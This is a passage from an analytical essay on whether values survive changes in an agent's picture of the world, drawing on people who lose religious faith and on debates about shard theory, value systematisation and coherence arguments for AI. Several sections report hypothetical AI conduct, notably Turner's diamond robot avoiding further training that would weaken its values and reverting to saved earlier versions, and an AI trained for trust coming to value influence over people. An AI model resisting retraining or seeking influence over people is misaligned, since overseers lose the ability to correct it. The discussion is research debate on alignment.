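The monastics deny something that most of us treat as basic, but they are closer to the child who gives up Father Christmas than to the agent whose physics has no atoms, because a monk can say what a lasting self would be and claim that there isn't one. One of Wei Dai's readers explained that Buddhism denies only an unchanging self and accepts a continuing stream of mental events. Science students come closest to replacing their ontology, but they kept their childhood concepts, and the researchers tested what they believed rather than what they cared about.

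Belief in souls might be a better example. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) considers someone who says she no longer thinks "souls" is a meaningful concept but still values people's souls, and suggests that most of us would call this irrational. She has given up the concept itself rather than concluded that there are no souls, so a stored rule about souls would have nothing to apply to.

Ruthenis thought history showed that people easily handle changes in their picture of the world, because we didn't stop valuing people when we learned that they were collections of atoms. His opponent answered that the medieval people who valued immortal souls were never convinced that they were wrong. They died, and later generations grew up with a different idea of a human being. If so, the example shows that a society can keep a value while its ontology changes, but not that any one person did. For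 evidence about individuals, researchers would need people who had changed their own idea of a human being.

Physics students do change their picture of the world a great deal within a few years. In one online argument about whether goals survive such changes, someone remarked that undergraduates don't usually lose their taste in art or stop having sex after a first course in quantum mechanics. Another participant stressed how strange the new picture is. On the interpretation this person favoured, physics describes an enormous tree of histories with different weights, rather than a single history of the world. The students keep their tastes through this change, but they also keep the concept of a painting.

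An explicit utility function could survive in the same way. One reader suggested building an agent that can form any new model but must always judge outcomes in its original terms, and thought that humans already seem to work like this. The agent would need to keep translating its predictions back into those terms. The coin robot couldn't do this because the prankster had removed its original terms. The people in the table's cases all still had theirs, so none of them faced the condition that makes an explicit utility function crash.

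### Why surviving values fit both models

The woman with four reasons to keep her promises can also have an explicit utility function. Suppose it gives the same weights as before to God's displeasure, her friend's disappointment, her reliability and her routine, and adds them up. Losing her faith takes 0.3 off the value of keeping a promise, which leaves 0.7 for a promise to a friend and 0.4 for one to a stranger. She keeps and breaks the same promises as the woman with four learned dispositions.

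If someone keeps most of her values after losing her faith, that is only weak evidence about which model fits her, because both models make it likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of most values surviving a loss of faith is 0.9 if they are learned dispositions and 0.8 if they are terms in an explicit utility function. An observer who began by thinking the two models equally likely, and then saw most values survive, should raise the probability of the learned model from 50 per cent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent.

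Now suppose that a fear persists although the person denies the belief that supported it, and that this has a probability of 0.5 on the learned model and 0.1 on the explicit one. The same calculation gives the learned model a probability of about 83 per cent. It would take 14 independent findings that most values survive to have as much effect.

Surviving values are strong evidence against an explicit function with only one term. If a person valued nothing except pleasing God, the chance that most of her values would survive a loss of faith might be 0.05, and their survival would raise the probability of the learned model from 50 to about 95 per cent. The wiki's believer, whose goals all rest on one belief, is therefore a poor model of most people who leave a religion. But someone who thinks that humans have utility functions can hold that those functions have more than one term.

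The monastics' fear of death seems to favour learned values, but the 0.1 for the explicit model may be too low. If a monk privately still expects to be the same person tomorrow, an explicit function that values his own survival would make him afraid too. Raising the figure to 0.4 lowers the probability of the learned model from 83 to 56 per cent. The monastics were also more afraid than other people, which the persistence of learned values alone can't explain. If Nichols and colleagues are right that the doctrine took away the comfort of surviving into another life, some of the fear may come from a fresh judgement about what death involves, which an agent with an explicit utility function would also make.

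### Findings that would tell the models apart

An explicit utility function determines how much a belief of a given strength affects conduct. If the woman gives God's existence a probability of p, her reasons for keeping a promise to a friend add up to 0.7 + 0.3p. She would start giving in to a temptation of 0.8 when p fell below one third, and would resist it again as soon as her faith returned. Learned dispositions might lag behind the belief for years, or change suddenly when she stopped going to church, even if her confidence in God had been declining steadily.

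A delay between a person's change of belief and her change in behavior would suggest that she acts on cached values, but she might just need more time to work out what her new belief implies. An immediate change in behavior wouldn't prove that she has a single stored rule either, because several separate dispositions could each respond to the outcomes she predicts.

Comparing the woman's honesty in different places would be more informative. If she has an explicit utility function and believes that a lie in the office displeases God as much as one in church, losing her faith should weaken her honesty equally in both. If her honesty depends on learned dispositions, it should weaken most wherever she used to think about God. Researchers could find the smallest temptation that makes her lie in each place, before and after she loses her faith. A drop of 0.3 in this threshold everywhere would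 favour the explicit function, while a drop of 0.3 in church and almost none in the office would favour dispositions, provided that she had agreed beforehand that God cared equally about both.

Another test is how a person behaves when she agrees that a reason no longer applies. Suppose she refuses to sign a false statement after swearing on the Bible, even though she would sign it without the oath, and says that the oath makes no difference to anyone. If she will give up a substantial sum to avoid signing, an explicit utility function would need a term for the oath itself. An observer can always add one, but if each puzzling refusal needs its own term, the list of terms begins to look like a description of separate dispositions.

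The clearest test would be to replace an agent's picture of the world with one in which the old terms were unavailable. An agent with an explicit utility function and no way to translate it into the new terms would have no ranking of the new outcomes, whereas an agent with learned values should still be drawn to some of them and indifferent to others, depending on which features activated its dispositions. It isn't clear how anyone could run this test on a person. People don't forget what "table" means when they learn physics, and an illness that destroyed the concept would probably damage much else.

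### What else could keep a value going

Even a striking result would be hard to interpret, because people's behaviour depends on their circumstances as well as their beliefs. A woman who leaves her church may still live among relatives who praise her for keeping promises. If she keeps them because she is still rewarded for it, we learn little from her about what happens to a value once its support has gone. Other people lose their community along with their belief. In RealClearReligion's *Let's Get Real About Loss of Faith* (2025), Chris Hanna, who stepped away from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints twenty years ago, says he has friends but no longer knows any old ladies, children or teenagers. He misses the "forced familial relationships of a ward" (his local congregation). If someone in his position became less generous towards children, the reason might be that he no longer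 knew any, not that his values had changed.

Another belief might also replace the lost one. For example, some people who learn that the brain is a physical system insist that human beings must be more than that, while others decide that free will never required anything more. The second group can go on blaming wrongdoers as before, with their revised belief as support. An experimenter who recorded only that they had given up their old idea of free will would conclude that blame didn't depend on it.

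Most studies rely on self-reports, and people have reasons to describe their own values favourably. Pope suggested on the AXRP podcast that other people's approval partly determines which of our tendencies we call values. A programmer might happily take a pill that made her better at JavaScript than at Python, but not one that stopped her being a good person. Both pills would change how she plans, but she identifies only with her tendency to be good. Similarly, someone who says after leaving their church that they still value honesty may be reporting that they endorse honesty rather than how often they lie.

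People also revise their accounts of what they used to value. One critic of Turner's gave the example of contraception. Before it was available, people seemed to value sex and having children as a bundle. Afterwards, many chose sex without children, and it now seems natural to say that they had valued sex all along. The critic suspected that a survey taken beforehand would have produced very mixed answers. Ruthenis suggested that we might even define values as whatever is robust to changes of ontology. Values would then survive by definition, and no observation of believers or anyone else could count as evidence that they do.

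Some people profess a belief that has little effect on them. If a man calls himself a Christian only because his family does, his kindness never depended on believing in God, so it will survive when he drops the label. One of Wei Dai's readers wondered how many of the Buddhists who deny their own existence only believe that they believe it. Researchers can't easily detect this with a questionnaire, but they might by observing how people behave when acting on the belief would put them at a disadvantage.

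People also choose whether to leave a religion, which affects who appears in studies of those who left. *Which values are stable under ontology* gives faith in God as an example of something hard to keep valuing without the belief, and Ruthenis offered three interpretations of what a person with this value really wants. She might want faith for its own sake, in which case she refuses ever to change her mind. She might want something that usually comes with faith, such as a sense of purpose, and can look for that elsewhere. Or she might want to believe the truth, and have thought that her religion was true. Studies of people who left will rarely include someone who wants faith for its own sake.

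An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that among 100 believers, 50 have values that rest mainly on God and 50 have values with plenty of other support. If 10 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second leave, 25 people will have left, 5 from the first group and 20 from the second. If only those 25 are studied, values would survive in 80 per cent of them, but they would survive in only half of all believers if everyone left.

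Some people leave a religion even though their values depend on it. The Week's *Is devout faith a blessing — or curse?* describes George Scialabba, who belonged to the Catholic organisation Opus Dei and lost his faith. A doctor reported that "the pieces of his life never came back together". His case shows that losing a belief can do lasting damage, though not how often it does. It doesn't favour the explicit model, because a utility function dominated by one term would produce this outcome, but so would a large set of learned values that had all formed around his religious life and depended on it for their rewards.

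### Can people serve as evidence about trained AI?

Turner and Pope think that researchers who want AI systems to share human aims should study how people come to have values. Pope made a habit of asking how humans deal with whatever problem he was worried about, and Turner defended the habit in an essay that starts from Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser. Nobody knows how to write a program that cares about real diamonds, but some people do care about them. There must be a correct causal explanation of how their brains came to care, whereas there may be no workable way to make AIXI care about diamonds.

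Turner compared the search for such a program to losing a phone and having a friend suggest an exact latitude and longitude. The friend might be right, but has no reason to pick that spot over any other. Turner would rather start with a mind that already has the property he wants. He expects the first AI systems with general intelligence to form their values through a process much more like a human lifetime of learning than like anything in AIXI.

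One reader objected that he knew of nobody who valued diamonds for their chemical structure. He thought people want them as symbols of wealth because of clever marketing. Turner replied that he felt a weak attraction to diamonds himself. This shows that a human value can attach to an object in the world, but the reader had identified a real difference between people and the agent Yudkowsky wanted. That agent would still know what to make after its model of physics changed, while someone who values a diamond for its sparkle or price may not care whether it is made of carbon.

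On the AXRP podcast, Pope gave another argument for copying the way people acquire values. Suppose someone wants to reproduce a painting but doesn't know which of its properties matter. A photograph captures the colours more accurately than a painter's copy, but the copy has brushstrokes and may even smell right, because the painter repeated the process that made the original. We don't fully know what human values consist of, so Pope would rather repeat the process that produced them than write a specification that might leave something out.

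Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope, pointed out that a camera is much easier to use well than a brush. Pope replied that the comparison fails on that point, because nobody has an alternative to learning that works at all. A more serious problem is that AI developers repeat only part of the human process, and if we don't know which parts matter, we can't be confident that the missing ones are unimportant.

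Critics of Turner's essay also doubted that human values would persist in an agent with very different powers. One argued that people treat one another well partly because they are about equally strong. We treat animals much worse, and a person who had been able to destroy any opponent since childhood would probably not care much about others. Even strong, healthy people have a reason to support rules that protect the weak, because they might fall ill and need that protection. An AI system that expected never to be weak would lack this reason.

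Turner's defenders replied that parents love children who are completely in their power, and that some people care deeply about animals. One agreed that a person with unlimited power since birth would probably turn out badly, but asked what makes the exceptions different. Another noted that picking the most caring of a thousand people takes only about ten bits of selection, like halving a crowd ten times. If such mild selection finds people much kinder than average, he thought, the processes behind kindness could probably produce much more of it. He added that no bird can lift a ton, but the principles of bird flight also apply to aircraft that can.

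This answers the claim that people are useless as evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular human value would survive in a much more powerful agent. The objection also matters for belief loss. If a former believer stays honest partly because her neighbours could punish her for lying, then equal power helps keep her honest, and her example isn't good evidence that an agent with nothing to fear from its neighbours would stay honest too.

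Another critic thought that human values seem stable only because humans can't change themselves very much. On this view, we call the parts of ourselves that stay the same our values, and different parts might stay the same if we could rewrite our minds and make ourselves far more intelligent. Turner imagined having pills that could give him any values he liked, and understanding their effects. He asked whether the critic really expected him to choose one that made him care about completely different things. This is a good reply to the idea that people would deliberately throw their values away, but the critic was more worried about gradual changes that seem reasonable at each step, such as the separation of sex from having children.

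The critic agreed that people are fairly good at extending their values to new situations, but thought the method might matter more than its origins in human experience. For example, people may have an instinctive grasp of numbers up to five, but they had to invent addition to deal with large ones. Turner doubted that the number sense was inborn. He said he wanted to find the principles behind people's success with new ontologies, without necessarily copying what they do.

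That success may have depended on the changes being fairly modest. *Which values are stable under ontology* argues that human values grew out of rules of thumb for satisfying inborn drives, and that these rules often use rough concepts that don't survive a deeper understanding. For instance, someone who dislikes betting may learn that every choice under uncertainty is a kind of bet. One reader replied that this uses the word loosely, since buying groceries has a low risk and a moderate reward, and a person can consistently buy them while refusing to gamble. Someone who can still distinguish gambling from ordinary risks can keep the value, but the essay is concerned with ontologies in which nobody would have a reason to make that distinction.

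### Where people and trained networks differ

Pope bases the comparison mainly on how people and language models learn. He told AXRP in 2023 that both learn mostly by prediction, and that a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning then steers the resulting system. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) adds a speculative account in which human values are mostly concepts that people learn through language, and reward helps connect those concepts to behaviour. If this is right, people and language models both get many of their value concepts from language. But they also differ in several ways that affect what happens after a change of ontology.

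| | People | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Continues throughout life | Usually stops when training does |
| Inborn drives | Genes set up reward circuits and reflexes | None, unless designers build them in |
| Power | Roughly equal to that of their neighbours | Could become much greater |
| Changing themselves | Slow and limited | Developers can copy or retrain them, and some systems might learn to alter themselves |

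Pope described work he credited to Anthropic that narrowed the difference between human and language model rewards by giving a model feedback on good and bad text throughout its early training instead of only at the end. Unlike a person, however, the model still received no rewards once people began to use it. Human rewards also change with age. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* noted that the sex drive rises at puberty because the body develops, not because the person has learned something. A teenager's values can therefore change while her picture of the world stays the same, which makes people harder to compare with a network whose designers fix its rewards in advance.

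The most important difference may be in how inborn drives become attached to particular things. In one experiment, a sprayer squirted salty water into rats' mouths, which they hated. When the rats were later made to feel short of salt, they went straight to the sprayer. Pope's explanation is that rats are born with a circuit that learns to predict the taste of salt. Over time, the circuit becomes connected to whatever comes before that taste in the rat's world model, including the sprayer. When the body needs salt, the circuit makes those things attractive.

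A mechanism like this could help an animal through a change of ontology. If the rat came to represent its cage in entirely new terms, the circuit could learn which of them predicted salt, and the drive would again direct the rat toward it. People may have similar circuits for emotions. Pope suggested that genes might affect how religious someone is by making awe more or less rewarding. Someone who lost their faith could then still be drawn to awe and find it elsewhere, and someone who liked the ritual might find it in a choir.

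Pope saw a parallel in the language model that had learned from labelled text. A user can put the label for good text before a request to draw on everything the model has learned about good writing. But the label depends on examples that people have marked. If the model later replaced its concepts, someone would have to mark new examples, whereas the rat's tongue would still detect salt.

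## Does reflection turn learned values into an explicit utility function?

People can examine their drives and reorganise them a little, which a rat can't do. An AI system that could read and rewrite its own network could do far more. If its learned values conflicted, it would have a reason to make them consistent, and it might end up with a single explicit utility function even though nobody wrote one into it. It could then crash the way the coin robot did.

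### The values handshake

Late in its story, Turner's diamond robot learns which situations activate which shards, because it has to predict what it will do in order to predict what it will see. Turner compares it to a person who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. If he doesn't know this about himself, he will wrongly predict that he'll walk past the bag on his way out without eating any.

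Suppose the robot is close to some diamonds and has a brief chance to acquire 100 more a long way off. Its disposition to look at diamonds is active because the stones are close, so it goes to look at them and misses the 100. It could have collected the distant diamonds first and still looked at the nearby ones afterwards. Turner calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that is better in some respect and worse in none, and he expects a robot to make it if it can modify itself. After enough of these changes, the shards settle on one utility function that applies in every situation. He calls this deal among the shards a *values handshake*.

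That example has an easy answer because the nearby diamonds will still be there later. Suppose the new function gives *a* points for each diamond acquired and *b* points for each hour spent looking at diamonds. The robot should then make the trip for any positive *a* and *b*. But if the trip means losing ten hours of looking that it can never make up, the robot should go only if 100*a* is greater than 10*b*, meaning that it values a diamond more than six minutes of looking. Its old dispositions may never have fixed that rate, since they were active in different places. The robot needs some rate to avoid waste, but many rates would work.

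In discussion with readers, Turner described a utility function as something an agent makes for its own use, a rule of thumb for making decisions without undermining its own goals. He imagined an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds but daydreams about dogs at work, and so ends up with less of both. It would want to stop daydreaming, but it wouldn't spend much effort working out what to do in strange situations it never expected to meet. One reader asked why the agent wouldn't go on to make a complete utility function, which would prevent unforeseen clashes and make it easier to merge with similar agents. The same reader worried that the shards might choose badly, or that competition might push AI systems into settling their values before they were ready.

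If Turner is right that the agent's effort goes mainly into situations it expects, the utility function will have gaps in situations it didn't expect, and a new ontology brings many of these.

### The coherence argument

Writers on AI safety have often argued more generally that capable agents will come to act like utility maximisers. They reason that if an agent's preferences don't fit any expected-utility function, someone can offer it a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards. A very capable agent wouldn't keep losing this way, so its preferences must fit such a function.

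In the simplest example, a robot has circular preferences. It prefers a ruby to a sapphire, a sapphire to an emerald, and an emerald to a ruby, and will pay £1 to exchange any stone for one it prefers. After three exchanges it has the stone it started with and £3 less. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses arguments of this type to defend all four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

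The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first step of the argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, isn't about losses. Money-pump arguments need further assumptions, and Thornley thinks they fail to show that an agent must satisfy completeness, the condition that it can compare any two options.

The agent that cares about dogs and diamonds might be unable to rank a dog against ten diamonds. This differs from finding them equally good, because an agent that found them equally good would prefer eleven diamonds to the dog, and this agent may not. If it swaps its ten diamonds for a dog, and later swaps the dog for nine diamonds, its preferences permit both swaps, but it ends up one diamond poorer. It can avoid the loss, without deciding how many diamonds a dog is worth, by never choosing anything it ranks below an option it has already turned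 down. It has given up ten diamonds, so it refuses nine and keeps the dog. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so Thornley doubts that they apply to this agent either.

Wentworth's *Why Not Subagents?* gives a reason to think such an agent would fill in its missing preferences anyway. John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. John values mushroom at 2, anchovy at 1 and pepperoni at 3. David values mushroom at 1, anchovy at 3 and pepperoni at 2. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

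Suppose on ten evenings they have mushroom and could change to anchovy, and on ten others they have anchovy and could change to pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, they eat mushroom ten times and anchovy ten times, which gives John a total of 30 and David 40. If they agree in advance to give up those vetoes, they eat anchovy ten times and pepperoni ten times, and the totals rise to 40 and 50. They now choose like a single person who prefers pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they may need to decide at random which vetoes to give up, so that neither loses by the deal.

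Wentworth argues that a mind made of several parts with vetoes has the same incentive, but he assumes that the parts all expect the same offers, and he leaves the choice of ranking to bargaining between them. Thornley replied to *Why Not Subagents?* that the loss arises only because the pair follow a "myopic veto rule", refusing any change that either of them dislikes at the time. An agent with a better rule could leave its preferences incomplete and still avoid the loss. So there may be some pressure towards a single ranking, but it doesn't follow that every capable agent must end up with one.

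Even if reflection did produce a consistent ranking, that ranking would only be a utility representation. An agent could avoid every money pump through many well-adjusted dispositions, without storing any utility scores, and it wouldn't break down if its ontology changed. In Turner's handshake, however, the robot seems to end up with a utility function that it actually uses.

### How narrow values become broad ones

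In *Value Systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) describes how an agent's values can become simpler without a bargain. An agent *systematises* its values when it learns to represent them as examples of something simpler and broader. Someone who is upset about a polluted river, a felled wood and a dead seabird might come to see all three as harm to nature, and then care about such harm in general. Ngo compares this with physics, where Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of relativity, a broader theory that also gives answers where Newton's had none.

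An agent that simplifies its values has to balance simplicity against keeping the values it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism. He thinks training could favour simplicity, because neural networks tend towards simple solutions that generalise well, or a model could reason its way to simpler values. The resulting values might be good or bad. An AI trained to be obedient and moral might come to value doing what people would have wanted on reflection, while one trained to form emotional bonds and appear trustworthy might come to value influence over people. Values can also become narrower. An AI that values resources in general may end up valuing money alone if its later training involves only money.

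Ngo thinks discussions of shards have neglected how much influence one value can lose in this process. A person might start out caring about honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its results, and begin lying whenever it is useful.

Ruthenis asked why any agent would do this to itself. If it loves Alice and Bob, it may find it useful to promote the health of the whole economy, but it would do so for their sake. He suspected that people drift towards abstract values because they forget which things were only means. Ngo replied that narrow values often aren't well defined. Two moral rules can conflict when neither has a clear priority. Or suppose someone wants a particular gear to keep turning, then learns that repairs are steadily replacing its atoms. The distinction between this gear and another one is no longer clear, and it is simpler to care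 about whichever gear drives the piston.

Ruthenis thought the gear example conflated a change in the value with a change in the owner's picture of the gear. That seems right, but it also suggests that a change of ontology can trigger systematisation. Ngo says his whole account is speculative.

### Which values come through?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied to Turner's diamond story in 2022. He doubted that the training would work, because a robot that learns only to approach diamonds won't learn to think, and harder tasks will also reward goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even if the robot did come to value diamonds, he thought the plan would fail once the robot started to reflect.

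His reason was that an agent can resolve a conflict among its values in more than one way. Many people who could never kill a hundred thousand people one by one could still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this about himself might resolve the inconsistency by deciding to care about distant victims as much as near ones, or to care less about the people in front of him. Reflection may also remove the stronger feeling and leave the weaker one. A man may greatly enjoy mocking his opponents and feel only faintly uneasy about it, yet keep only the unease after thinking it over.

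Suppose, for example, that the robot's concern for diamonds has a strength of 0.9 when it is in a maze and 0.2 when it is thinking about its own design, while its curiosity has strengths of 0.3 and 0.6 in those situations. Curiosity would then have more influence when the robot decided what to become, even though anyone who had watched it in mazes would expect its concern for diamonds to dominate its future. One reader of the exchange expected something like this, reasoning that the dispositions that already guide the robot's planning will also guide its first plans to change itself. Another suggested treating reflection as one more training situation and rewarding the robot when it concludes that it wants more diamonds.

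Turner answered that a robot motivated mainly by diamonds would reject a utility function that it predicted would lead to no diamonds. For the same reason, the robot in the story avoids further training that would weaken its concern for diamonds. Turner accepted that a value needs to be active during reflection to survive it, and that strong values may combine to remove one they conflict with, such as the enjoyment of mockery. He called this a live worry but did not think it made the outcome impossible to predict.

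I think these arguments are less opposed than they look.

Turner's argument shows that an agent will tend to protect whichever concern controls its decision. Soares's argument gives a reason to doubt that training in mazes would make a concern for diamonds control that decision, though it doesn't show that some other value would. Turner's argument also depends on foresight. The robot judges each proposed function by its present concept of a diamond, so a function that scores diamonds in those terms will look safe. The problem appears only when the ontology changes, and the robot's caution won't help unless it foresees that change.

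### What deliberation does to language models

Researchers have tested whether language models become more consistent when they reason before answering, though nobody has observed an AI system carry out a values handshake. In the ladder test by Ajayi and colleagues, reasoning made GPT-5.4 more consistent at all three sizes, but still far from perfectly consistent.

Other results point the other way. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked models which of ten broad values, such as security and achievement, their advice should encourage in a given situation. The models then gave the advice, either at once or after four steps of written reasoning. A score of 1 meant that the advice agreed perfectly with the stated values, and random answers scored about 0.3. Reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.45 to 0.42 and also lowered the scores of two small open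 models, but it raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four, from 0.48 to 0.50. GPT-4o's reasoning often brought up values such as power and achievement that were then missing from its advice.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, reasoning made three of four small models more likely to favour an option because of its position, and gave the fourth a stronger bias in the opposite direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that models' mistakes on science questions and programming tasks became less consistent as their reasoning grew longer, although this concerns skill more than values. These results are evidence against assuming that more thought always brings more coherence. But the models in all these studies reasoned briefly about a task and couldn't rewrite themselves, so the results are little evidence of what a long period of self-modification would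 do.

### People who systematise their morals

Ngo's clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral feelings as other people and comes to care mainly about total welfare. Many other people simplify their morals to a lesser degree. Ngo suggests that Westerners often judge acts by the harm they do, and so are less likely to condemn, say, eating a dead person who had consented. One of his readers, drawing on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, added that this habit is strongest among educated people. Another suspected that people simplify their morals partly to signal approved values, a motive that might not apply to a machine.

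Suppose a utilitarian believes that pleasure is a single quantity that adds up across people, and then becomes convinced that brains contain no such quantity. If she values only total welfare, she has lost the concept she used to value everything. Someone with twenty separate moral habits would lose only those that relied on that concept. But a broad theory also settles cases that separate habits leave open, such as how to treat an unfamiliar animal. The utilitarian might therefore have fewer small crises but be more vulnerable to a large one.

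This assumes that the theory has replaced her other values. One of Ngo's readers often doubted that this was true of self-described hardcore utilitarians, and thought they were more like a confused verbal part of the mind fighting with other parts. A second reader compared a moral theory to a map, and said that a person still has the values it leaves out and will probably feel bad if she acts against them to follow it. If these readers are right, a utilitarian whose theory failed would still care about a friend in trouble, as Yudkowsky's former believer in divine commands did, and could start again from there.

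These are anecdotes and arguments. Ngo and his readers cite no study that followed people with highly systematic morals through the loss of a founding belief, so whether such people's values are more at risk is still open. Religion might offer a way to find out. A reader mentioned the writer David Chapman's view that fundamentalism is fairly recent, and began when religions started to systematise their values in response to secular thinkers. If so, researchers could measure the values of people in fundamentalist and less systematic churches, and see who kept more of them after leaving. People who leave a strict church may also lose more of their friends and family, so researchers would have to allow for that.

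### Before or after the change of ontology

Suppose Turner's robot has completed its handshake, and its utility function gives one point for each diamond it makes and two for each hour it spends near one. If it then discovers that it is a program running on many computers, "near" loses its clear meaning and the function can't produce a total for any plan. The robot has to repair the function before it can compare plans, and it faces all the difficulties that de Blanc's agent did.

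Now suppose the robot makes the discovery first, while its values are still separate. Its disposition to be near diamonds stops responding, but its disposition to make them still works. When the robot later writes a utility function, the function is complete and uses the new terms, but it assigns no value to being near diamonds. The robot has lost what may have been its stronger value without weighing it against the other, and the new function contains no record of the loss.

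A robot that systematised early would have good reason to keep its old dispositions to fall back on, since it would end up with fewer diamonds if its utility function failed. In Turner's story, the robot also saves earlier versions of itself and returns to one if its values drift. That would be less useful here. An earlier version would have the old world model as well as the old values, so the robot would sooner or later make the same discovery again. If it restored only the values, they would still refer to things that its new model couldn't represent.

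The two changes may also happen at the same time. The sudden gain in self-understanding that worries Turner also lets the robot reorganise its values. Ngo thinks AI systems might not systematise their values until they meet something new, much as a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. In either case, some dispositions might already have stopped responding by the time the agent began to decide what it valued.

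An agent might also systematise only some of its values. Ngo notes that people have strong views about making their morals consistent but rarely feel any need to do the same for their taste in food. An AI system might have a stored utility function for the matters it had thought through and separate dispositions for everything else. A change of ontology could disable the function and leave the dispositions working.
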